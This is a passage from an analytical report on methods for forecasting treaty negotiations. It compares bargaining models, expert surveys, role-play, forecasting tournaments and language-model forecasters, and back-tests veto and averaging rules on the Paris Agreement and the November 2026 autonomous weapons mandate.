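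Three of the eight misses were by 4 points or less, and a slightly different reading of the treaty could have avoided them. Others were large, such as the one for the rule on strengthening national pledges over time, where the range was 25 to 45 and the outcome was 65. Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita attributed one wide range to countries making only small concessions. This suggests that the ranges show how far apart the parties remain rather than how wrong the inputs or the model might be. A diplomat who read them as margins of error would have been far too confident.

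They also forecast how long each dispute would last. In the model, the talks on loss and damage ended in the ninth round, which they took to mean well after December 2015, perhaps in 2016 or 2017. The talks on strengthening pledges ended in the twelfth round, probably well into 2017. Governments settled both disputes at the Paris conference, which had a deadline. Negotiators may have accepted terms in the last week that they would otherwise have argued about for another year. There is no obvious way to include that pressure in a model that counts rounds.

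### Changes after the first forecasts

The forecasts the team scored in 2016 differ somewhat from the ones it had published before the conference. Stokman and Thomson had used influence scores from negotiators, while Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita had used scores from members of the team. To make the methods comparable, the team reran the exchange model with its own scores after the conference. It also added forecasts from the Predictioneer's Game for the 2050 and 2100 goals, which nobody had published in advance.

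The revision did not flatter the exchange model. Scored against the same outcomes, the October forecasts have a mean error of 23.8 with all issues linked and 18.5 with separate groups, almost identical to the later figures. (These are calculations from the published forecasts, and the team had slightly altered two of the scales in the meantime.)

Individual forecasts changed by about 7 points on a typical issue, more than the averages did. With all issues linked, the forecast for how strictly countries would check one another's emission cuts fell from 57 to 44. The team describes the two sets of influence scores as highly correlated, so even small disagreements about who is powerful may change the advice a government would receive.

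### What had the governments agreed to?

To score the forecasts, the researchers had to place the Paris Agreement on each issue's scale. They first asked 12 independent experts, and six replied. On eight of the 13 issues, the experts' answers spanned more than 20 points. A member of one large negotiating team told the researchers that delegates had spent much of a conference in May 2016 working out what they had decided in Paris.

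The researchers then coded the text themselves, twice, with nearly identical results. They published the articles they had relied on for each score, so readers can check their work. But two codings from the same team may share assumptions, and these coders had also produced the forecasts. They placed five of the 13 outcomes at undefined points on the scale. For example, they coded the 2050 goal as 10, halfway between no goal and a qualitative one.

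Governments often reach agreement only by using vague wording, which lets each of them claim success at home. For example, Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement says that each country's next plan "will represent a progression" beyond its current one, whereas treaties normally use "shall" for a clear obligation. The team coded this rule on strengthening pledges as a binding principle, at 65, but a lawyer could reasonably call it non-binding, at 40.

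| Mean absolute error, calculated | Coded as binding (65) | Coded as non-binding (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average | 14.9 | 13.3 |
| Exchange model, restrictive | 18.6 | 17.2 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 19.5 | 17.6 |
| Always 50 | 18.8 | 18.5 |

Both models beat the guess of 50 by about a point under the non-binding reading, but under the binding reading one matches it and the other is slightly worse. The experts' lead over the best model is also fragile. It totals 48 points across the 13 issues, and moving a single outcome by 20 points can change the lead by up to 40.

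The same vagueness affected the experts' answers. On who should pay for climate finance, 66 per cent expected the agreement to invite developing countries to contribute (20 on the scale), and 29 per cent expected it to require some of them to contribute (60). Kallbekken and Sælen pointed out that one proposed phrase, "countries in a position to do so", could fit either option, since each country might decide for itself whether it was in such a position. Two experts who expected the same wording could therefore have given answers 40 points apart.

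An AI treaty would probably contain phrases of this kind, such as a duty to report "serious" incidents "where appropriate". Before the talks end, a forecaster should write down which wordings would count as binding and which would not. People who made no forecasts should then score the final text. If their scores differ by 20 points, a 4-point difference between two forecasting methods is very weak evidence that one is better.

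## Experts, role-players, forecasting tournaments and language models

For the Paris talks, a survey of experts came closer to the outcome than either bargaining model. An analyst could also have people act out the negotiation, recruit forecasters with good track records or ask a language model. Researchers have tested all of these methods against real events, but seldom on where on a scale an agreement will fall, which is what bargaining models predict.

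### Acting out the dispute

Around 1999, managers at the New Zealand electricity company Contact Energy took the roles of their rivals' managers in a series of trading simulations to learn how those rivals would behave in a newly competitive market. They ignored the result because it contradicted what they believed, but one of them later said the exercise "had already foretold the future".

Green (2002) tells this story in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* and then tests whether role-playing works more generally. He compared three groups of forecasters on six real conflicts. People with no special knowledge read a description of a conflict and said what they expected. Game theorists did the same by email. Role-players, most of them university students, each took the part of someone in the dispute and negotiated for up to about an hour, and Green counted the group's decision as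 its forecast. Everyone chose from the same list of possible decisions.

| Percentage of forecasts correct | Chance | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Manufacturer's deal with a distributor | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football pay dispute | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Steel company's investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
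| Drug company's disputed product | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |
| Average without the drug company (calculated) | 28 | 27 | 28 | 61 |

The game theorists' lead over the unaided judges comes entirely from the drug company case. Without it, both groups were about as accurate as chance. That case was also the least like a negotiation, because the company's directors were deciding among themselves and the consumers on the other side were absent.

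Green's follow-up study, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004), covered eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research, and found that game theorists no longer did better than students using unaided judgement. Game theorists were right 31 per cent of the time, students 32 per cent and role-players 62 per cent. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, adds a cheaper method, in which forecasters compare the dispute systematically with similar past ones. Forecasters using this method were right 45 per cent of the time. Experts who used no formal method were right about one time in three, and expertise made no apparent difference.

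### Do these experiments count against bargaining models?

Green defined game theory as whatever game theorists do when someone gives them a practical forecasting problem. He emailed 558 game theorists, and 21 sent forecasts, spending an average of about 40 minutes on each conflict. Five economics students rated the theorists' explanations from 0 to 10 for how much they applied game theory, and the average was 2.2. The experiments show that knowing game theory doesn't make someone a good forecaster of conflicts. They didn't test the expected-utility model, which involves interviewing specialists for weeks and running their scores through a program.

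There were also very few conflicts. Green's statistical tests treat each forecast as separate evidence, but all 22 groups that played the nurses' dispute worked from the same description. If that description made the right answer easy to find, all 22 benefited. Role-players did better than game theorists in five out of six conflicts, which could easily be luck (p = 0.22 on a sign test), though the size of the gaps between them is more persuasive.

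In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, J. Scott Armstrong argued that the remaining biases in the design favoured the game theorists. He was not a neutral judge, since his earlier experiments supplied most of the role-play data, but the follow-up results support his view.

The list of possible decisions is a bigger problem for forecasting a treaty. Choosing between three or four listed outcomes is much easier than predicting the treaty's text, and whoever writes the list has already done some of the forecasting. Treaty talks also have far more parties. Green's largest role-play had ten roles, while the Paris study included sixteen countries and blocs even after simplification.

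Still, Green estimated that ten role-plays of one conflict would take only about 50 hours of expert time, including 40 to describe the conflict. An analyst who has already interviewed specialists for a bargaining model has most of that description and could use both methods.

### What forecasting tournaments gained

Philip Tetlock's study of expert judgement, published in 2005, collected about 29,000 forecasts from 284 experts. Most questions offered three possible futures, such as no change, more of something or less of it. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical rules. They outperformed a group of Berkeley undergraduates, as Collins notes in *Expert Political Judgment*, but were no better in their own fields than outside them.

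Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) caution in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the study wasn't designed to bring out the experts' best, though people often cite it as proof that experts are useless. The experts were anonymous, and there were no winners or losers. From 2011, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies paid five university groups to compete to produce the most accurate forecasts, and Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, won.

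Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe experiments they ran inside the competition. More than 2,000 volunteers signed up for the first year, and over two years participants gave probabilities on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without 45 minutes of training in probability. After the first year, they put the best 2 per cent, whom they called *superforecasters*, into teams of their own.

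The competition used the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities given to each possible outcome. If someone says an event is 90 per cent likely and it happens, the score is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. Always saying 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

| Average Brier score, second year | Forecasts in a question's first week | Forecasts in its last week |
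|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters in the first week did about as well as untrained individuals in the last week, when the answer was often becoming obvious. Timing therefore affects accuracy as much as method does, so a fair comparison between a bargaining model and a group of experts has to use forecasts from the same day. In the Paris study, the experts answered before either model's forecasts came out.

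Tetlock and colleagues put the gain from training at about 10 per cent and the gain from teamwork at about the same. Better ways of combining the forecasts added 35 per cent over a plain average. The group gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the combined probability away from 50 per cent. A standard formula for this last step, which forecasters call *extremising*, is:

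adjusted probability = *p*ᵃ ÷ (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

With *a* = 2.6, a combined forecast of 70 per cent becomes 90 per cent. If five officials each think a deal is 70 per cent likely, but base this on different evidence, together they know more than any one of them, so the combined forecast should be above 70. If all five had read the same newspaper article, it should stay at 70. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that superforecaster teams needed no extremising because their members had already shared what they knew.

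Extremising works for probabilities but not for positions on an issue scale. If several experts expect an agreement to fall at 60, their consensus is no reason to forecast 80.

The winning method was on the right side of 50 per cent in 86.2 per cent of its daily forecasts, close to the 90 per cent that Feder reported for the CIA's model. But the tournament's organisers chose the questions and the scoring rule, and the count includes forecasts made when a question was about to close. Neither figure measures how far off a forecast of a treaty's terms would be.

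An analyst of AI talks may not need superforecasters. In a 2022 tournament, 169 specialists and superforecasters answered questions about long-term risks, including those from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

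### Tetlock and Bueno de Mesquita

Bueno de Mesquita welcomed Tetlock's findings about experts. He believes that expertise is an accumulation of facts and that experts are not trained to turn facts into forecasts. The two also agree that a forecasting method should be tested against rival methods and that the results should be open to inspection.

Tetlock and Bueno de Mesquita disagree about what game theory can contribute. Tetlock pointed to a *Financial Times* contest in which readers had to guess two-thirds of the average guess, on a scale from 0 to 100. If everyone reasoned perfectly, everyone would guess 0, but the right answer was about 18. Bueno de Mesquita replied that the readers wanted to win a trip on Concorde, and that anyone who expected many ties at 0 had a reason to guess higher. He showed that a reader who averaged the guesses from the first four or five steps of the reasoning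 would guess between 17 and 20.

That calculation fits the result, but he made it after the result was known. With two steps the same method gives 28. The theory doesn't fix the number of steps, just as it didn't fix the number of bargaining rounds in the expected-utility model.

Tetlock also warned that anyone can predict every war by predicting war all the time. Bueno de Mesquita had a better answer to this warning. In his back-test of countries' levels of democracy after 1980, his second model was wrong about whether a government's form would change in only 8 of 98 countries, while always predicting change would have been wrong in 26.

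In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner proposed a test under a neutral referee. Part of the test would compare the model with the average forecast of the experts who supplied its inputs, a comparison missing from the CIA's record. Bueno de Mesquita agreed to take part. He explained in Cato Unbound's *IARPA and Open Testing Methods* (2011) that his method needs a continuous range of outcomes. It can handle yes-or-no questions, but he finds them uninteresting because they leave no room for compromise.

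This is a real obstacle to comparing the two approaches, but a small one. A tournament could ask three yes-or-no questions about the invented talks on incident reporting:

| Question | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Will there be at least a voluntary promise? | 70% |
| Will there be at least a legal duty? | 30% |
| Will there be inspections and fines? | 5% |

Subtracting each answer from the one above gives a 30 per cent chance of no duty (0 on the issue scale), 40 per cent of a voluntary promise (40), 25 per cent of a legal duty without penalties (70) and 5 per cent of a legal duty with inspections and fines (100). The distribution has an average of 38.5 and a median of 40, either of which can be compared with the compromise model's 46. It also includes the chance of failure.

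Forecasters can also combine the two approaches. Mellers and her coauthors describe research on six US presidential elections in which the average of forecasts from polls, experts, statistical models and a betting market was more accurate than any one of those sources.

### Language models against skilled forecasters

Language models have recently become about as good as skilled human forecasters on questions like those in the tournaments. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs seasonal contests between its professional forecasters and forecasting bots. A score of 0 means the ten best bots matched the professionals, and a negative score means they did worse.

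| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The scores come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which found no statistically significant difference in the latest season. An analyst's choice of bots still matters, because a team of all 274 scored −12.1 and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

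Another comparison, ForecastBench, mixes questions from prediction markets with questions that software generates from databases. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Earlier that year, ForecastBench's creators had expected this to happen in November.

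Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. The company has a commercial interest, but the objection is fair, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus results don't have this problem because people and bots compete in the same season. Those results support the same conclusion.

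It is less clear how much this helps with treaty talks. On its market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price, so copying it would have been a very good strategy. A dispute over one clause of an AI convention will usually have no market price to copy.

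The institute also planned to add quantile questions, which forecasters answer with a range of values instead of a single probability and which would be closer to a bargaining model's task. For now, an analyst can put the three questions about incident reporting to several language models in an afternoon and use the answers as a baseline for a bargaining model.

### Simulated diplomats

Language models could also play the roles that Green's students played. An analyst would give each copy of a model one government's public statements and instructions, let the copies negotiate a text, and place the resulting text on the issue scale. Repeating this a hundred times would take little effort and produce a distribution of outcomes.

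There is little evidence that AI-simulated talks predict the outcomes of real negotiations. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened the titles and abstracts of 79,954 papers published between 2018 and April 2026 and found 12 that evaluated AI on foreign policy tasks. At most some of those 12 tested simulated talks against real outcomes. They mainly screened research on AI and its governance, so political science journals may contain other relevant papers.

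Pozniak and Sania give several reasons why such tests are hard. The board game *Diplomacy* has fixed rules and moves, whereas governments can negotiate over the rules themselves. Governments also hide what they want, so nobody can check whether a simulated delegation had the right goals. Pozniak and Sania recommend breaking foreign policy work into smaller tasks that researchers can check. Forecasting the final wording of one clause would be a good example, because the wording eventually becomes public even if the reasons don't.

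A hundred simulations are also worth much less than a hundred independent forecasts. Write each simulated outcome as

outcome = truth + shared error + random error

Averaging many simulation runs reduces random error but not a bias that all the runs share. If a language model compromises too readily, every delegation it simulates will too, however many runs are averaged. Analysts could reduce this problem by using models from different developers, though those models may share some of the same biases.

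Researchers also can't simply rerun Green's experiments with language models, because the conflicts and their outcomes have been in print for decades. Green disguised the steel company's investment decision and threw out a forecast from a game theorist who recognised the artists' protest. Finding a published case that the forecaster won't recognise is much harder when the forecaster is a language model.

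### Coding positions and salience from documents

A more modest use of language models is to supply a bargaining model's inputs. The analyst collects each government's statements and writes an issue scale that defines 0, 40, 70 and 100. The language model then processes one government's documents at a time and returns either a position with a supporting passage or a note that the government hasn't taken a position. Repeating this with different language models and differently worded instructions shows how stable the scores are. A person who hasn't seen those scores should code a sample of the same documents for comparison.

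Estimating salience takes more inference. The language model can compare how much of a statement each issue takes up, how early it appears and whether the government has raised it repeatedly over the years. But a delegation may say little about its most important issue to avoid revealing how much it would concede to get what it wants on it.

Benoit and Laver validated language models' scores for party manifestos by their correlation with expert ratings, but correlation is the wrong test for scores used in a bargaining model. Suppose a language model avoids extreme scores and codes every position as 25 plus half its true value. Its scores correlate perfectly with the true positions. In the invented talks, the compromise forecast hardly changes, from 46 to 48. But Party A, which wants no duty at all, now appears at 25, so the veto rule allows any duty up to 50, although Party A would block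 all of them.

A validation study should therefore report the average distance between the language model's scores and the experts', especially for the parties nearest the status quo. It should also report how much the final forecast changes, as Sprinz and Zolotov did for German forest payments.

### When the language model knows the ending

A language model trained in 2026 has text about the Paris Agreement in its training data. If a researcher uses it to code governments' positions from documents written in 2014, it may place those positions closer to what the governments later signed than the documents support.

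A bargaining model can look much better if a language model shifts the positions even slightly towards the actual outcome. For example, if the talks on incident reporting end at 70, the language model might move every position a fifth of the way towards 70.

| Forecast | Error with honest positions | Error with leaked positions |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise model | 24.5 | 19.6 |
| Weighted median | 30 | 24 |
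| Always 50 | 20 | 20 |

The compromise model now appears to beat always guessing 50, although its treatment of bargaining has not improved. In general, moving every position a fraction *k* of the way to the outcome multiplies the error of both the average and the median by 1 − *k*. Their ranking stays the same, so a researcher who compared only formulas that use the leaked positions might not notice the leak. The risk of being misled is greatest when comparing those formulas with a naive baseline or with experts who answered before the talks ended.

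A language model can get information from after the forecast date through web search or from its training. Researchers can block later web pages by restricting searches to an archive of older ones, but *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that an archive cannot remove what a model has already learned. The paper therefore uses only questions dated after the training of every model in the test.

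For the same reason, *AI forecasting in 2026* argues against treating back-tests as proof that a bot forecasts as well as superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for instance, reported matching superforecasters on 498 ForecastBench questions that earlier researchers had studied. The live results from 2026 are much stronger evidence.

Removing the names of countries and treaties from the documents may help, but a language model could probably still identify the Paris talks from their subject matter. A better check is to have two models code the same documents, one trained before the talks ended and one trained after. If the later model's scores are closer to the final text, and human coders who have only the old documents agree with the earlier model's scores, the later model is probably drawing on training data about the outcome.

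## The November 2026 decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years drafting an international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. They did not decide whether it will be legally binding. A majority had already said they were ready to start negotiating, but a few military powers were reluctant, and any one government could block a decision. The conference is therefore a useful case for comparing forecasts that average governments' positions with forecasts that apply the veto rule.

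### What the governments decided

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Their Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November and ran past its deadline into the early hours of Saturday the 21st.

The legal news site Jurist reports that a group of government experts will "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The group will then recommend either a binding protocol to the convention or a non-binding framework. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*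 (2026) also names Israel among the arms producers whose opposition weakened the agreement.

Much of the dispute was over the verb "negotiate". The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told the news agency AFP that some countries had objected to it and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Thöni defended the result as a significant step forward, but the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down".

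Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots coalition had counted 98 states as supporters. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is slightly stronger than Jurist's description, in which the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating one.

### What they already had

The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) records that the expert group's previous mandate, from November 2023, was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The new mandate calls for the instrument itself, but neither mandate specifies the instrument's legal force.

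The group met for 30 days over three years and agreed on a report in September 2026. For the first time, governments had a common description of lethal autonomous weapons, and they accepted that complying with the law of war requires human control and judgement. But the group cut several passages from the report during the last week. Ireland regretted that the report no longer required the weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable, and no longer called for new legal reviews after a weapon was modified. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

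Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In a working paper published by the United Nations (2025), 44 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. By 4 September 2026, 76 states had said so, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An August briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026) had put the number of parties at 66. These states had endorsed drafts written before the final cuts.

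The group's old mandate was due to end in 2026. If the conference had agreed on nothing, the mandate would have lapsed, so a lapse was the legal status quo. But diplomats could reasonably have expected a last-minute extension if everything else failed. The veto rule's forecast depends heavily on which of these two outcomes is used as the starting point.

### Placing sixteen governments on a scale

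The issue scale for this back-test has five equally spaced points:

| Point | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | The mandate lapses and the group stops meeting |
| 25 | The group continues its discussions, much as before |
| 50 | The group drafts an instrument whose legal force is undecided |
| 75 | Governments negotiate an instrument whose legal force is undecided |
| 100 | Governments negotiate a binding protocol |

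The actual outcome was 50 on the scale. The scale's equal spacing is arbitrary, because nobody has measured whether replacing "elaborate" with "negotiate" matters as much as replacing "discuss" with "elaborate".

The positions come from statements that governments made at a preparatory meeting from 7 to 9 September. The sources are two United Nations transcripts, both titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). One is an automatic transcript of the first day, and the other covers the second day. Neither is an official record.

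The author assigned the scores after the conference, knowing its outcome. A good result here would therefore illustrate how the formulas work, but would not be evidence that they can forecast.

| Position | Parties, with assumed military capability | Number of parties | Total capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | United States (100), Russia (70), India (40), Israel (25), South Korea (25), Singapore (10) | 6 | 270 |
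| 50 | China (80), United Kingdom (30), Germany (25), Japan (25) | 4 | 160 |
| 75 | France (30), Norway (10) | 2 | 40 |
| 100 | Brazil (10), Mexico (10), Austria (5), Ireland (5) | 4 | 30 |
| Total | | 16 | 500 |

The capability scores are rough guesses at relative military strength and don't come from a dataset.

Some positions were easy to code. Russia said the group "should remain a forum for discussions", and India wanted it to keep deliberating and to have enough time to do so. Brazil and Ireland wanted a mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Norway asked for negotiations and hoped for a binding result, but didn't want the mandate to rule out guidelines or other practical measures.

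The states at 50 were vaguer. Germany wanted to deepen work on "a meaningful instrument". China supported developing new rules and called for a mutually acceptable mandate, which could describe almost any point on the scale. France said the next mandate could be one for negotiations but that it would work towards whatever could win consensus, so 75 may overstate what it was prepared to insist on.

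The United States was the hardest country to place. It asked for a multi-year mandate, more meetings and more detailed work on how existing law applies, which suggest a position of 25. But it also said that exchanges of national practice would inform "the elaboration of an instrument". That phrase was easy to overlook in September, but knowing that the conference has since adopted the verb "elaborate" makes it tempting to move the United States to 50.

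### Equal weights and military weights

With equal weights, the average position is:

(6 × 25 + 4 × 50 + 2 × 75 + 4 × 100) ÷ 16 = 900 ÷ 16 ≈ 56

Weighting each position by capability gives:

(270 × 25 + 160 × 50 + 40 × 75 + 30 × 100) ÷ 500 = 20,750 ÷ 500 = 41.5

This is the compromise model with the same salience for everyone. The unweighted average is about 6 points too high, and the weighted average is 8.5 points too low. The unweighted median is 50, which matches the outcome exactly. The weighted median is 25, a forecast that the group would only continue talking.

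The plain average looks better than it should because of which governments are in the table. Six of the sixteen favoured continued discussion, a much larger share than the number of governments supporting negotiation would suggest for all 128 parties. Limiting the table to the "main" parties had already given the military powers extra weight. Cuba, Panama, the Philippines and Sri Lanka also called for negotiations on a binding instrument at the September meeting. Adding them to the table at 100 raises the plain average to 65.

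The full membership is harder to score, but the count of 70 parties in favour of negotiations gives a rough idea. Suppose those 70 stood at 75 and the other 58 wanted only discussion:

(70 × 75 + 58 × 25) ÷ 128 ≈ 52

If the 70 all wanted a binding protocol and the others were at 50, the average would be about 77. The unweighted median is at least 75 in either case, because 70 is more than half of 128. A forecaster who treated the conference as a majority vote would therefore have predicted negotiations.

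### Changing the inputs

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its last column gives the highest outcome that every party would prefer to a lapse under the veto rule.

| Change | Plain average | Capability-weighted average | Weighted median | Veto rule's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 41.5 | 25 | 50 |
| US position 50 | 57.8 | 46.5 | 50 | 50 |
| US position 0 | 54.7 | 36.5 | 25 | 0 |
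| Russian position 50 | 57.8 | 45.0 | 50 | 50 |
| Russian position 0 | 54.7 | 38.0 | 25 | 0 |
| US and Russian salience halved | 56.3 | 44.9 | 50 | 50 |
| Higher salience for the most active speakers | 56.3 | 38.7 | 25 | 50 |
| US capability halved | 56.3 | 43.3 | 50 | 50 |
| US and Russian capability doubled | 56.3 | 37.3 | 25 | 50 |

The capability-weighted average stays between 36 and 47 when any one input is moderately wrong. The weighted median is less stable. Moving the United States from 25 to 50, which is tempting in hindsight, changes the median's forecast from continued talks to the actual outcome.

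Automated Decision Research counted how often each country spoke at the group's March session, which gives some information about salience. Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil each spoke at least ten times. The higher-salience version in the table assigns 100 to the four of these countries that are among the sixteen and 50 to the other twelve. The forecast falls to 38.7 because two of the four have the largest and third-largest capability scores, and both have positions of 25. Large delegations may speak more often regardless of salience, but the count is a reason not to assume that only the campaigners for a treaty cared about it.

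Military capability may also be the wrong kind of power to measure. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so Ireland has the same formal right to object as the United States. Capability matters mainly because an agreement would achieve less without the states that build these weapons. Singapore argued in September that a treaty would hardly be effective without them. A good capability score for these talks would measure how much each government's absence would reduce the value of the agreement. The scores might look similar for the United States and Russia, but Israel or South Korea could deserve more than 25.

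### Why a large majority moved the text so little

Each additional state that supports a binding protocol raises the weighted average a little, however weak the state is. If another 60 small states, each with a capability of 1, wanted a binding protocol, the average would rise from 41.5 to 47.8.

Under the veto rule, those 60 states would make no difference, because consensus lets the most reluctant party set the limit. If a lapse is placed at 0, a government whose preferred outcome is 25 will accept anything up to 50. The states at 100 prefer any new mandate to none. The possible outcomes therefore run from 0 to 50, whether 70 governments want negotiations or 120 do.

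The contrast with the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution, supports this explanation. One General Assembly resolution called on the convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A month later, the convention's parties could not agree to use the word "negotiate". Voting for a resolution commits a government to less than agreeing to negotiate does, but the different voting rules probably explain much of the difference in outcome.

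The counts also measure different kinds of support. Automated Decision Research had recorded 130 states in favour of a binding instrument in general since its monitoring began, but only 76 that wanted to negotiate from the existing draft. A forecaster who entered all 130 at 100 would have overestimated how many governments were pushing for a protocol in November.

The outcome was at the top of the veto rule's range, as it would be if the majority pushed the reluctant states to the most they would accept. But the exact match depends on the scale being equally spaced. If continued discussion were at 20 instead of 25, the upper limit would be 40, and the rule would have excluded the mandate that governments adopted.

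### Which fallback did governments have in mind?

So far, the status quo has been defined as the mandate lapsing. If the reluctant governments instead expected the old mandate to be extended, their status quo was 25, the position that six of the sixteen wanted. Those six would then have rejected any change, so the veto rule's forecast would be 25.

Several supporters of a treaty tried to rule out that fallback. According to the United Nations transcript, Brazil said merely continuing the group's deliberations "is not an acceptable outcome", and Ireland and Switzerland said much the same. Panama doubted that repeating the same discussions was worth the cost and suggested at most five days of meetings if the old mandate continued.

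Under the veto rule, these threats weren't credible, because Brazil's position is 100 and an extension at 25 is closer to that than a lapse at 0. But refusing could still be rational for Brazil. If the group ceased to exist, supporters might find it easier to start talks elsewhere, as governments had done for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. As an alternative, Palestine proposed in September that governments convene a dedicated conference under Article 8 of the convention if the conference didn't agree on a negotiating mandate.

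The reluctant states had reason to worry about this. Russia said that discussing the subject in another forum would be counterproductive, and India warned against parallel sets of rules. Scoring a lapse at 0 may therefore understate how bad it would have been for both countries.

Suppose Russia thought there was a 20 per cent chance that a lapse would lead to treaty talks elsewhere, and disliked that prospect as much as a binding protocol, 75 points from its position. There was otherwise an 80 per cent chance of a simple lapse, 25 points away. Its expected loss from failure would be:

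0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 75 = 35

Russia would then accept anything within 35 points of its position, up to 60. If the chance of talks elsewhere were 50 per cent, its expected loss would be 50 points and it would accept anything up to 75, which represents a mandate to negotiate. The majority's size could therefore affect the outcome indirectly even under consensus, because 70 governments could start a rival process far more easily than seven.

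A related adjustment, which follows from the bargaining theory behind the compromise model, gives more weight to parties that lose less from failure. If failure hurt the six states at 25 only half as much as everyone else, their weights would double and the forecast would fall from 41.5 to about 36. The actual outcome was higher than both forecasts, which is slight evidence that the six states also wanted the group to continue. All six did ask for further work within the convention.

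### Refusal points that governments don't reveal

To apply the veto rule, an analyst needs to know the worst result each government would accept, but governments usually announce what they want instead. In their September statements, none of the six states at 25 named a mandate it would refuse. Russia promised to work constructively towards a mandate acceptable to all. The United States said that the group would need enough time and meetings "regardless of the words of a future mandate".

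Governments had good reason to be vague. Russia, for example, kept quiet about what it would accept. If it had announced that it could live with a mandate to draft an instrument, others would have treated 50 as the starting point and asked for 75. If it had announced that it would accept nothing above 25 and then agreed to 50, other governments would have taken its next refusal less seriously.

The formula fills in the missing information by assuming that a government dislikes an outcome 25 points above its position exactly as much as one 25 points below. Nothing in the September statements supports this. One government might see almost no difference between discussing and drafting but consider a mandate to negotiate a serious threat, while another might object to any mention of an instrument.

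Past conduct provides some clues. A few delegations had just removed widely supported passages from the September report, and the rest accepted the cuts to save the consensus. At the preparatory meeting, Russia accepted the rules of procedure only on condition that non-governmental groups did not accuse states, and said the decision would be "null and void" if they did. An analyst might conclude that Russia was prepared to hold up meetings over lesser matters. Panama complained that governments were using consensus "as a power of a veto".

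If some governments at the conference really would not accept "negotiate", then at least one refusal point lay between 50 and 75. But Thöni didn't name the countries, and a government can object to a word to get something in return. They might have given way if the talks had gone on for another day.

An analyst should therefore use a range of refusal points in the veto rule instead of a single calculated one. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the strictest government would refuse anything above 25, a 50 per cent chance that it would refuse anything above 50 and a 25 per cent chance that it would refuse anything above 75. If the majority always gets as much as that government will allow, the outcome will be 25, 50 or 75 with those same probabilities.

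### Leaving the reluctant states out

Supporters could still pursue a treaty without the military powers. For France, Norway, Brazil, Mexico, Austria and Ireland alone, the plain average is about 92 and the capability-weighted average is about 86. The veto rule allows a binding protocol, since even the governments at 75 prefer it to no agreement.

This calculation assumes that the six would keep the same positions outside the convention, which is doubtful. France wanted the work to stay in a forum that includes the main military powers. South Africa supported a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks. Some governments scored at 75 or 100 may have wanted a treaty only if the United States and Russia took part. An analyst should rescore their positions for each forum.

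### How good were the forecasts?

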